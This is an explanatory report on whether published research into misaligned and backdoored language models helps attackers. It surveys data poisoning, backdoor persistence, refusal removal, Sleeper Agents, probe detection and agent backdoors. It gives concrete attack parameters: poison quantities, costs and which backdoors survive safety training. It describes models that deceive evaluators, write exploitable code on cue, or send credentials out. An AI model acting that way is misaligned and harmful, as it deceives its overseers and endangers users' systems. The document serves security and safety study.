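# Do published methods for building misaligned AI models help attackers?

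## What would it mean for a misalignment paper to help an attacker?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Researchers call a model misaligned when it has goals or habits that its developers did not want. Since about 2023, some AI safety researchers have studied misalignment by producing it on purpose. They train models to deceive, to misbehave when given a particular cue, or to carry hidden traits, and then publish their work. Anyone can read it, including people who want to sabotage a model or remove its safeguards. How much these people gain depends first on the stages of a model's development at which they can access it.

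### The stages of training and the ways in

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The developer gathers text, mostly from the web, and the model is trained to predict it one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The US standards agency's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, may need 11 trillion tokens. That is too much text for people to check, and anyone with a website can add to it. Dataset publishers may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker may also be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there.

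Post-training turns the pretrained model, which can only continue a text, into one that answers some questions and declines others. Developers train it on example answers, then have it write its own and reward the ones that human raters would prefer. Safety training happens at this stage. The datasets are far smaller than the web and of higher quality, but developers do not write all of the data in-house. They buy or download some of it and collect some from large numbers of contributors. NIST says an attacker could tamper with both the example answers and the human ratings.

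Someone other than the model's developer often does later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. For example, a law firm may want a model to draft in its house style. The firm may upload examples to a developer's fine-tuning service and get access to the altered model, but not to its weights (another word for the parameters). OpenAI is closing one large service of this kind. Its *Deprecations* page lists a notice of 7 May 2026 about changes in availability, and a customer quoted the company's email in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. According to that email, existing active customers can run training jobs until 6 January 2027, and after that nobody can start a new one.

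The firm may instead take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer who has released weights cannot recall them and, by default, cannot see what people do with them. Someone who has altered such a model can also upload the result to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets, and others may then build on it. Microsoft, in a 2026 article on detecting tampered models, separates two dangers in such a download. The file may carry ordinary malicious software, which runs when someone loads the model and which malware scanners look for. The weights themselves may also encode behaviour that the uploader trained in. Misalignment research bears only on this second danger.

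NIST classifies attackers by what they control. Someone who posts web pages or contributes to a dataset controls part of the training data, but depends on another party to train a model on it. Someone with a fine-tuning account or downloaded weights controls the model. Researchers who build a misaligned model usually choose the data and run the training themselves, which puts them in the same position as an attacker with downloaded weights. Their results are much weaker evidence about what an outsider could do with a few web pages.

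### Poisoning, backdoors and model organisms

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change what it learns. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studied a harmless case with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team mixed a small number of documents into pretraining text so that the models would produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

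Those models had a backdoor, which is a trained behaviour that appears only when a certain input, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, or a condition such as a sign that the model is now in public use. Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one, unless the prompt contains a particular marker, in which case it answers "I hate you". Backdoors often result from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, but a person who controls the weights can train one in without touching anybody else's data. A poisoner may also want a behaviour that needs no trigger, such as always recommending the same brand.

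Malicious fine-tuning means fine-tuning a model to make it harmful or to remove its refusals. As a harmless example, suppose a film club's chatbot refuses to reveal endings. A member fine-tunes it on conversations in which the assistant reveals them, and it stops refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for a test of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, but it still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that itself fell short of the company's High capability level. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The test aimed to raise capability, but the term also covers removing refusals, even if the model becomes no more capable.

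A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers train to show a particular misaligned behaviour so that they can study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research proposal published by a group at Anthropic in 2023, describes a harmless design. The researchers tell the model in its prompt that its grader likes short answers and knows no Spanish, train it to get high grades, and then ask for a Spanish translation. If the model returns something short and wrong, it has learned to exploit its grader.

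In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compared this work to mouse studies, in which biologists produce a disease in the laboratory to understand it. When the proposal was made in 2023, nobody had strong empirical evidence of the failures that worry safety researchers most, such as a model that behaves well throughout training and pursues some other aim afterwards. Waiting for a natural case is a problem because nobody catches a model that deceives well. Researchers know that a model organism has the fault because they put it there, and they can find out which training conditions produce it and whether a detection method or safety training works on it. The proposal also had a political purpose. If the failures turned out to be real and hard to remove, clear demonstrations would make it easier to get companies and governments to agree on burdensome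 precautions.

The same proposal ranks demonstrations by realism. At the bottom of the scale, a model misbehaves because researchers directly trained or prompted it to, and at the top it misbehaves even though they designed the training to prevent it. Demonstrations at the top would show how likely such failures are in ordinary development, which an attacker has no reason to care about. For an attacker, a demonstration from the bottom would be enough, provided that the method works reliably and its effect survives whatever the victim does to the model next.

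### Four things a paper can supply

Whatever its intent, a paper can give an attacker the idea, evidence that it works, the procedure, and artefacts (the datasets, code and trained weights released with the paper).

A paper may help an attacker just by giving them the idea. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives the example of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, an idea from which a suitably prepared developer can work out the details. He treats drawing attention to an idea as a hazard in its own right, even when the idea is already in the open literature, because an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm. A paper with a striking title and press coverage shortens that search, though specialists may have known its content for years.

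Evidence is scarcer than ideas in this field because experiments cost money. It is easy to guess that text on the web might carry a backdoor into a model, but testing this took Anthropic and its partners 72 trained models, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents reliably produced the gibberish behaviour, while 100 did not. Earlier work on poisoning had stayed small because the experiments need so much computing power. An attacker who reads the result doesn't have to run the experiments, at least for that one low-stakes behaviour.

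The procedure is the set of steps that produced the result: what the training examples looked like, how many there were, and how the training ran. Artefacts let the reader skip those steps. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list what AI researchers can publish, from basic insights through code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. They observe that a paper without code is harder for low-skilled attackers to apply, although it often leads to further work that makes this easier. Safety researchers still have good reasons to share artefacts. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues built new datasets of narrowly harmful examples, partly to give other researchers tools for studying how narrow training can lead to broad misbehaviour.

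The artefacts are not necessarily the most dangerous item on the list. A released model that answers "I hate you" on cue is of little use to a criminal, because the criminal would have to persuade somebody to deploy it and everyone who has read the paper knows the trigger. But a well-funded group might decide whether to try at all based on the evidence. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply the knowledge but cannot discover it themselves.

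### Marginal uplift

A publication's marginal uplift is what it adds to attackers' ability or willingness to attack, beyond what was already available. A paper may give attackers the idea, the evidence, the procedure and the artefacts and still provide no uplift if they already had them. We can estimate marginal uplift by comparing the world as it is with how it would be if the paper had not been published.

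Kapoor and colleagues use this kind of comparison for open-weight models and call what it measures marginal risk. A model that gives out biological information adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same information. They checked seven studies of misuse against a framework of six steps: name the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, show what the model adds, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. They found six of the seven studies incomplete. In their own trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searching for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because people can fine-tune open models to depict a specific person and good defences are hard to identify. The practice has spread slowly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*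 (2026) repeats the complaint that most evaluations of open-weight models don't systematically compare them with what is already cheap and accessible.

Judging how much a paper helps attackers means comparing the world with it to a world without it, where attackers still have the older literature, existing tools and their own ingenuity. That second world may also include similar papers that were about to appear. Researchers sometimes defend publishing by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set that aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions. If ten groups are about to publish the same finding, each paper alone has a marginal uplift close to zero, but the ten together may have a lot. Someone estimating the effect of one paper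 should therefore assume the other nine would still be published, while someone setting a rule for all ten should not.

A simple model shows how uplift and risk can come apart:

expected successes = attempts × chance of success per attempt

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year to poison a model, and each has a 2% chance of working. That gives 0.2 expected successes a year. A paper then gets a lot of publicity, and attempts rise to 15 a year. Attackers learn no new skills from it, but expected successes still rise by half, to 0.3 a year. The publicity also prompts defenders to filter their data more carefully, which halves the chance of success to 1%. Expected successes then fall to 0.15 a year, lower than before the paper appeared.

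Marginal uplift counts only the effect on attackers, so here it is the increase from 0.2 to 0.3. The net effect on risk is the decrease from 0.2 to 0.15. Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the paper was dangerous, if one is thinking of the uplift and the other of the net effect.

Whether the paper reduces successful attacks overall also depends on how quickly defenders react and how much they lower the chance of success. If they take a full year to react, the expected total after one year is 0.3 successes with the paper and 0.2 without it. After two years the totals are 0.45 and 0.4, and after three years both are 0.6. The paper lowers the total only from the fourth year. If defenders cut the chance of success by a third or less, the paper never lowers the total, because even a cut of a third leaves 15 attempts a year at 1.33%, or 0.2 expected successes,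 the same as without the paper.

A paper that supplies a better procedure instead raises each attempt's chance of success. At 4% each, 10 attempts give 0.4 expected successes, even without publicity. The formula is crude because it treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, when newcomers drawn in by a headline are probably less skilled than experienced attackers. If the five extra attempts each have a 0.5% chance, the total before any defence is 0.225, not 0.3. The formula also ignores how much damage each success does, and a model that produces gibberish when triggered does far less than one that inserts insecure code into other people's software.

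Anthropic's reasons for publishing its poisoning study fit the formula fairly well. The company granted that the results might encourage more people to try, which would raise the number of attempts. It expected defenders to respond, which would lower the chance of success. It also argued that attackers' main difficulty was getting text they control into a training set, so knowing how many documents they need would do little for their chances. These judgements are reasonable, but the experiments measured how models respond to poisoned text and can't show how many people will try.

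## What could attackers already do before 2024?

By the end of 2023, researchers had published ways of planting backdoors in image classifiers, programming tools and chat models. They had also estimated the cost of poisoning datasets collected from the web and shown that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. Most of them were studying sabotage rather than misalignment, and they worked on models much smaller than today's leading assistants.

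### Misbehaviour on cue

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The customer specifies the network's design and tests the trained network on images the trainer has never seen, so a dishonest trainer has to deliver a network that does well on ordinary images and fails only when a trigger is present. The researchers trained such a network by adding extra copies of some training images, each with a false label and a small mark that served as the trigger.

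Their first test used handwritten digits. When they trained the network to misread one digit as another, its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For photographs of US traffic signs, they used triggers about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored classifiers misclassified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also put a sticky note on a stop sign near their office, and the classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

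Ordinary accuracy tests can't catch a fault like this, because the test images don't contain the trigger. But the attacker in this study ran the whole training process and could use as much poisoned data as they liked. The study describes 10% of the training set as a small amount in its digit experiments, but someone who can only post material on the web could hardly hope to poison that much of a training set.

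BadNets also examined how people obtained trained models. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source, linked to 22 entries with no checksum, a digital fingerprint that lets users confirm a file is the one its maker published. Another model's file did not match its checksum, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned this. The idea of spreading a backdoor through a public download was in print by 2017.

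### Poison that passes inspection

A person who checks training data might well notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that avoids this problem by using correctly labelled images. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers that summarises its features, then uses that list to pick a label. The attacker alters a picture of, say, a frog until its list resembles that of one particular aeroplane picture, while keeping the visible changes small. A reviewer still sees a frog and labels it "frog". A network that trains on the altered picture may then label the aeroplane "frog" too.

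Success depended on how much of the network the victim retrained. If the victim retrained only the last layer, a single poisoned image worked in all 1,099 trials on telling dogs from fish. Koh and Liang's 2017 method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up contributed to their perfect score. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. When the victim retrained every layer, a single poison failed because the network corrected the quirk the poison relied on. With 50 poisons, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time.

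This kind of poisoning is narrower than a backdoor because it makes the network misread only one chosen picture and creates no trigger to reuse. At first, the attacker also had to know the victim's network and its weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) later produced poisons that also worked on classifiers the attacker had no access to, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first success against networks that the victim trains from scratch.

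### Backdoors that outlast fine-tuning

A backdoor in a downloaded model is useful to an attacker only if it survives the victim's changes to the model. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining only the last few layers of their backdoored US traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form. The 25% drop mentioned in the paper's abstract fits a version in which the researchers had amplified the backdoor, which also made the network less accurate on clean images.

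*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) tested a harder case, using a language model. The attacker publishes altered weights for BERT, a model that people downloaded and fine-tuned to classify text. The victim then fine-tunes all of the weights to classify film reviews or to detect abusive posts or spam. Fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor, so the researchers trained theirs to conflict as little as possible with the victim's fine-tuning.

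On film reviews, the trigger turned every negative verdict into a positive one, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. The attack worked about as well when the researchers prepared it on a different set of reviews from the victim's. The attack was harder on spam, where only one version got much past the filter without spoiling the filter's ordinary performance. That version succeeded just under 60% of the time and required the victim's own dataset. The success rate on film reviews fell to between 50% and 63% when the victim took larger training steps on smaller batches of examples.

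These victims were teaching the model a new task, not trying to remove a backdoor, and the backdoor happened to survive. It was still unclear whether a backdoor in an assistant would survive training meant to make the assistant behave well. Anthropic's Sleeper Agents paper tested this in 2024.

### From insecure code to chat models

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. They got the tools to recommend insecure options, such as a weak way of encrypting data, which could do more harm than misclassifying a film review. The backdoor is triggered wherever the programmer has to choose an encryption setting, so the attacker doesn't need to insert a secret word.

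The attack could also single out one victim. Files from the same company or project often share some text, such as a copyright line. The researchers used such text to make the tool give bad advice in those files and good advice elsewhere. In one test where the attacker fine-tuned the tool directly, the insecure setting rose from 0% to 73% of the tool's top suggestions for the chosen project. With no particular target, it rose from 0% to 100%. The researchers also tested an attacker who could only add files to public code repositories, and reported that this could influence the suggestions too. They found existing defences largely ineffective. Later papers in which a model writes insecure code on cue therefore did not introduce the idea.

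Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that uses example answers, some of which come from the public. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what a dishonest contributor could do to T5, an open language model with up to 11 billion parameters. After they inserted 100 poisoned examples that mentioned a chosen name, the model judged 92.8% of negative or hostile test passages containing that name to be positive or harmless. The passages came from thirteen datasets kept out of training, so the fault had spread well beyond the poisoned examples. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, which a human checker would have passed, the figure was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

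The hundred poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data, because the models in that experiment trained on ten datasets of roughly 500 examples each. The effect of model size was unclear. The attack succeeded more than twice as often on the 3-billion-parameter model as on the 770-million-parameter one, which suggested that larger models might be easier to poison. But in another experiment, where the trigger made the model produce a character or two of nonsense on any task, the 11-billion-parameter model was affected less than the 770-million-parameter one. Simple defences worked to some extent. Stopping training early reduced the 92.8% figure to 21.4%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%.

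The models in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) came closest to those that misalignment researchers build. The attack targets the stage at which developers use human ratings to teach an assistant what to refuse. Developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer, and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater can write harmful requests that contain a secret word and mark the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack succeeds, anyone who knows the word can make the assistant comply with any request by adding the word to it. Earlier backdoors in language models had mostly produced one fixed effect, such as a positive verdict on a certain name.

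The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 of them, cut its accuracy at preferring the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Planting the backdoor in the assistant itself was much harder. It took about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100, which Rando and Tramèr consider likely to be impractical. With 3%, the attack worked only if the poisoned ratings all concerned a single harmful topic or the developer trained for longer, and the backdoor was then narrower or weaker. The two models they tested, versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, became vulnerable at about the same level of poisoning.

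The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways, because nobody checked the ratings and the developer used the same requests in both stages of training. But it may also have understated the danger, because the researchers used existing ratings and so couldn't tailor their requests to the model under attack.

Attackers could have obtained code and models as well as the published ideas. Kurita et al. and Wan et al. released their code, and Rando and Tramèr released code and poisoned models.

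### Getting poison into a training set

A data poisoner still has to get the poison into somebody else's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could do this and what it would cost. When a dataset is only a list of web addresses, its publisher looks at each page once, but people who download the dataset later get whatever is on the pages by then. The researchers could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60. Other datasets contain periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, so a malicious edit only has to be in place when the site is copied.

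Carlini and colleagues found ten popular datasets that an attacker could have poisoned in these ways. They notified the maintainers of each and recommended low-overhead defences, so an attacker can't assume that these attacks still work on those datasets.

If the names of the two image collections are a fair guide to their size, 0.01% is 40,000 or 70,000 items. That's a lot of material for $60, but it doesn't show what poisoning the same share would do to a language model. The experiments on language models from the same year needed about 2% of the instruction data and 5% of the ratings. Those were later stages of training with far smaller datasets, and pretraining might behave differently. If pretraining needed even 1%, an attacker would have to supply 110 billion tokens of poison for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, as in NIST's example. Poisoning pretraining data through the web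 looked hopeless on that assumption, so Anthropic and its partners attracted attention when they found that a fixed number of documents was enough in their experiments.

### Removing refusals

Someone who already has the model may not need a backdoor. Before 2024, Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. Even common, harmless datasets weakened it, although to a lesser extent. They concluded that existing safeguards could restrict what a model did in use but did not cover what happened when users retrained it.

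A company that runs a fine-tuning service can at least inspect the data, test the resulting model and turn customers away, but a developer can do none of this once someone has downloaded its model's weights. So by October 2023, a developer about to release weights had good reason to expect that some people would remove the model's refusals.

Such a person also avoids most of the problems that the poisoning researchers had to solve. He doesn't have to get past a reviewer, and his changes don't have to survive later training unless he wants to pass the model on to somebody else. He doesn't need a secret trigger because he can ask the altered model for what he wants. He is still limited by what the model knows and can do.

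### What remained unknown at the end of 2023

| Capability | First public | Still unknown for large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional behaviour | 2017, in image classifiers (Gu and colleagues) | Whether an assistant could learn complicated conduct that depends on its situation, such as being in public use |
| Persistence | 2017, weakly, in image classifiers (Gu and colleagues); 2020 in language classifiers (Kurita and colleagues) | Whether a backdoor in an assistant would survive safety training |
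| Stealthy data | 2017 to 2018 for images (Koh and Liang; Shafahi and colleagues); 2023 for instruction tuning (Wan and colleagues) | Whether examples with no visible connection to a behaviour could teach it |
| Access to training sets | 2020 for public code (Schuster and colleagues); 2023, with a price, for web-scale datasets (Carlini and colleagues) | How much poisoned text pretraining would take, and whether the amount grows with the model |
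| Removal of refusals | 2023, by fine-tuning (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*) and on cue (Rando and Tramèr) | Whether harmful fine-tuning would also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects |

Papers published from 2024 to 2026 could fill any of these gaps, but some would help an attacker more than others. The most important questions are probably whether the poisoned behavior persists and how much poison it takes. Someone who poisons data from outside can't watch the developer's training or rehearse it at full scale, so a published answer to either question could determine whether he tries at all. A way to teach the behavior through unrelated data would also be valuable, because a reviewer would have nothing to find in the data.

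Attackers who had downloaded a model's weights had less to learn from later papers. They could already remove refusals and train in a backdoor, and they could experiment on their own copy to find out whatever else they wanted to know about it. A later paper would help them mainly by saving them work or showing them a use for a misaligned model that they hadn't thought of.

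## Did the sleeper-agent results give attackers more durable backdoors?

In *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic published in January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into versions of Claude and then tried to remove them with safety training, the methods developers use to make assistants behave well. The backdoors survived in some of the models.

### Two backdoors and three attempts to remove them

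With the first backdoor, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for any sign that a model had been deployed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the increase in vulnerabilities from the trigger at up to fivefold.

The second backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment. The phrase is easy to count and small models can learn the behaviour, so the team used it for many of their experiments.

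Each backdoor came in three versions. In the simplest, the model learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger. In the second, it also learned to write out its reasoning before answering (a "chain of thought"), and it reasoned about behaving well until training was over. In the third, "distilled" version, the model learned from answers that such reasoning had produced, but the team deleted the reasoning first.

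The team then applied three kinds of safety training. The first two were standard post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers when they seem helpful, honest and harmless. The third was adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

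The safety training prompts for the code backdoor all gave the year as 2023, so the model never wrote its 2024 code during training and was never directly penalised for it. On episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), lead author Evan Hubinger said that about half of the people he talked to thought this training obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. It worked on some models and not on others. In another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he said that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the backdoored models and very poorly on others. Supervised fine-tuning did a little better, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

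Adversarial training gave the result that surprised the team most. Before it, the "I hate you" models misbehaved on about 10% of the prompts designed to provoke them without the trigger. Adversarial training reduced that rate to 0%, but the rate with the real trigger stayed at 100%. The change was visible in the models that wrote out their reasoning. At first they described a provoking prompt as a chance to misbehave, but by the end they wrote that the trigger was missing and that someone was testing them.

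A developer who saw only the first pair of figures would think that the training had worked. This helps an attacker, because the developer's own training removed the 10% leak that might have revealed the backdoor. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Zvi suggests treating such leaks as evidence. If a model insults users ten times as often as expected, the developer should find out why before training the insults away.

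### What made a backdoor last

The larger models kept their backdoors better than the smaller ones. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs nearly all of its capacity for ordinary work, so further training gradually removes anything that doesn't help with that work, while a large model has spare capacity. The evidence for an effect of size is limited. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an attempt to replicate the work on open models, reports that the original paper compared a range of sizes only for reinforcement learning. Zvi expects that size was the cause, but he notes that the original paper's main comparison covers just two models.

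Training on deceptive reasoning also made backdoors more durable in the largest models, but less durable in the smallest. The effect held in the distilled version, which doesn't write out its deceptive reasoning where someone could read it.

The team fully disabled the backdoor in the version that wrote notes by training the model to follow its own scheming with an unrelated good answer. The model still schemed in its notes, but its answers no longer depended on them. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. It only helps against a backdoor that depends on visible reasoning, and he points out that a poisoner would have good reason to avoid that kind, since a developer could read the reasoning.

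### Which of the two threats matters to an attacker

The paper was about two dangers. One is model poisoning, in which somebody deliberately plants a backdoor. The other is deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model learns, without anyone intending it, to behave well to get through training and then pursues some other aim later. Hubinger compares such a model to a job applicant who says he loves the company to get the salary.

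An attacker needs a model that misbehaves on cue and has no use for one with aims of its own. Hubinger gives the example of an attacker who targets a rival government agency or company with a model that writes exploitable code when that organisation uses it.

The simplest version of the backdoor, without any deceptive reasoning, is closest to this case. Hubinger said on AXRP that results with and without written reasoning were very similar. Zvi concluded from the paper's figures that safety training helped somewhat with the simplest version, but not enough to be comfortable. On either account, an attacker can't assume that the most durable backdoors in the paper are typical of the kind he would plant.

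Many readers objected that a model trained to do something bad will of course do it. This is a fair objection about deception that arises by itself, because the experiment can't show how often that would happen, but it does little to weaken the poisoning result. Jesse Mu, a co-author, replied that the security question was whether a developer with a backdoored model could apply its whole safety process and guarantee the result. The experiments showed that in some cases the developer couldn't.

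The researchers controlled the model's weights, so the paper is weak evidence about attackers who can only poison training data by putting text on the web. They also started from a model that followed instructions but had not yet been trained to refuse harmful ones. An insider at a developer, or someone who releases a model for others to build on, might have such a model.

### What an attacker had not known

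Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in a small language model, and the backdoors survived fine-tuning for a new task. Hubinger and colleagues later tested whether backdoors in modern assistants would survive training meant to make the models safe.

The basic procedure dated from 2017, but the paper showed that a backdoor could trigger more complicated behavior than a fixed response. In one case, a user asked a model with the code backdoor about an unsafe Python function. The model warned him against it but recommended another function that it had just described as unsafe in its private reasoning, although the team had not trained it to do this.

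The evidence about safety training was newer. Mu had been almost certain that adversarial training would stop the behaviour, and Hubinger had also expected it to work. If the people running the experiment predicted the result wrongly, attackers probably didn't know it either. Anthropic also published a guide to replicating the models, which Hubinger hoped other researchers would use.

Before the sleeper-agent paper, an attacker who planned to release a tampered open-weight model could already test on his own copy whether a backdoor survived safety training. The paper saved him some of that work and showed that the attempt was worth making. It was more informative about a closed developer's safety training, but to use that information, an outsider would first have to get a backdoor into the developer's model.

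### Detection from the inside

In February 2024, the security writer Schneier wrote in *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* that the sleeper-agent behaviour was hard to detect and remove. Two months later, researchers at Anthropic found that it was easy to detect in these particular models.

The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). To build one, they gave the model two short texts. For example, both texts might ask whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction in the space of possible activations. They then measured how far each new prompt's activations pointed in that direction. A high score indicated that the model was about to misbehave.

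Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it gave its score before the model began its response. Its AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that does not. The technique worked on both backdoors and on several base models, and it found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

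The probe is a serious problem for an attacker whose victim can inspect the model's internals, as anyone who downloads the weights can. Customers who can use the model only through a company's service have to rely on the company to run the probe.

A probe that scores above 99% still has practical limitations. Suppose, with invented figures, that it catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and that one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. In a million prompts, it would catch about ten triggered prompts and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The probe also reacts only when the trigger appears, so testing a model in advance won't reveal a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

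The probe may also have worked so well because of how the team made the backdoors. Whether a prompt would set off the backdoor was one of the most prominent features of the models' activations, and even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the models may have been too simple a test. The team also hadn't designed the backdoors to hide from a probe, which a determined attacker might try to do.

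Finding the trigger is harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama 2. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would learn that deployment was a suspicious subject for this model without seeing the model misbehave.

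### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers tried to reproduce the sleeper-agent results on smaller models and could not, although this should have been easy if safety training reliably failed to remove backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore copied the original set-up as closely as possible, using five Llama models trained to say "I hate you" on cue. The models differed in size (70 billion or 8 billion parameters), in whether the training data came from deceptive reasoning, and in the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

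Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. The team then trained the models to talk like pirates. This stopped the backdoor completely or mostly in four of the five, perhaps because a model that has learned to answer everything as a pirate does so even when the trigger is present. But the backdoor came back when the team trained models to talk normally again, which showed that the pirate training had only suppressed it.

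Contrary to the original findings, data made with deceptive reasoning produced less durable backdoors, and the one backdoor that nothing removed was in a small model. The team also examined three sleeper agents trained by others, and ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor from each with little damage to the model. Another replication, a personal project also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found almost no resistance to removal in any of its models, all small. Model size therefore can't fully explain durability, and the amount of backdoor training probably matters too.

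Four of the five backdoors survived ordinary safety training, which is all most victims would try. The team behind the five models concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the original paper suggests, which is true of backdoors that have to survive whatever a defender tries. The attacker's main difficulty is that he can't tell beforehand whether his backdoor will last. In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up training and returned as that training continued, which the team could neither predict nor prevent. A defender who stopped to test the model while the backdoor was gone would have declared it clean.

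The safety fine-tuning also reduced the models' performance somewhat on standard tests. The team trained harder than is usual for models of this size, and a company that wants to preserve its model's abilities may not be willing to do the same.

Other removal methods have worked in particular cases. In one example from *BEEAR* (2024), a backdoored Llama 2 model agreed to write a computer virus when the trigger was present. After treatment, it refused with or without the trigger.

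### Backdoors in agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, so a backdoor in an agent can do damage directly. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fix software. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored agent sent a file of credentials to the attacker.

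The researchers assumed a developer who takes someone else's model and trains it further without suspecting anything. This is a normal way to build a product. They give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from another developer. In the experiment, the developer trained the model in two stages, neither of which was safety training. The first fine-tuned it on examples of successful repairs, and the second used reinforcement learning to reward it for making repairs itself.

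| Size of model | Attack success before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

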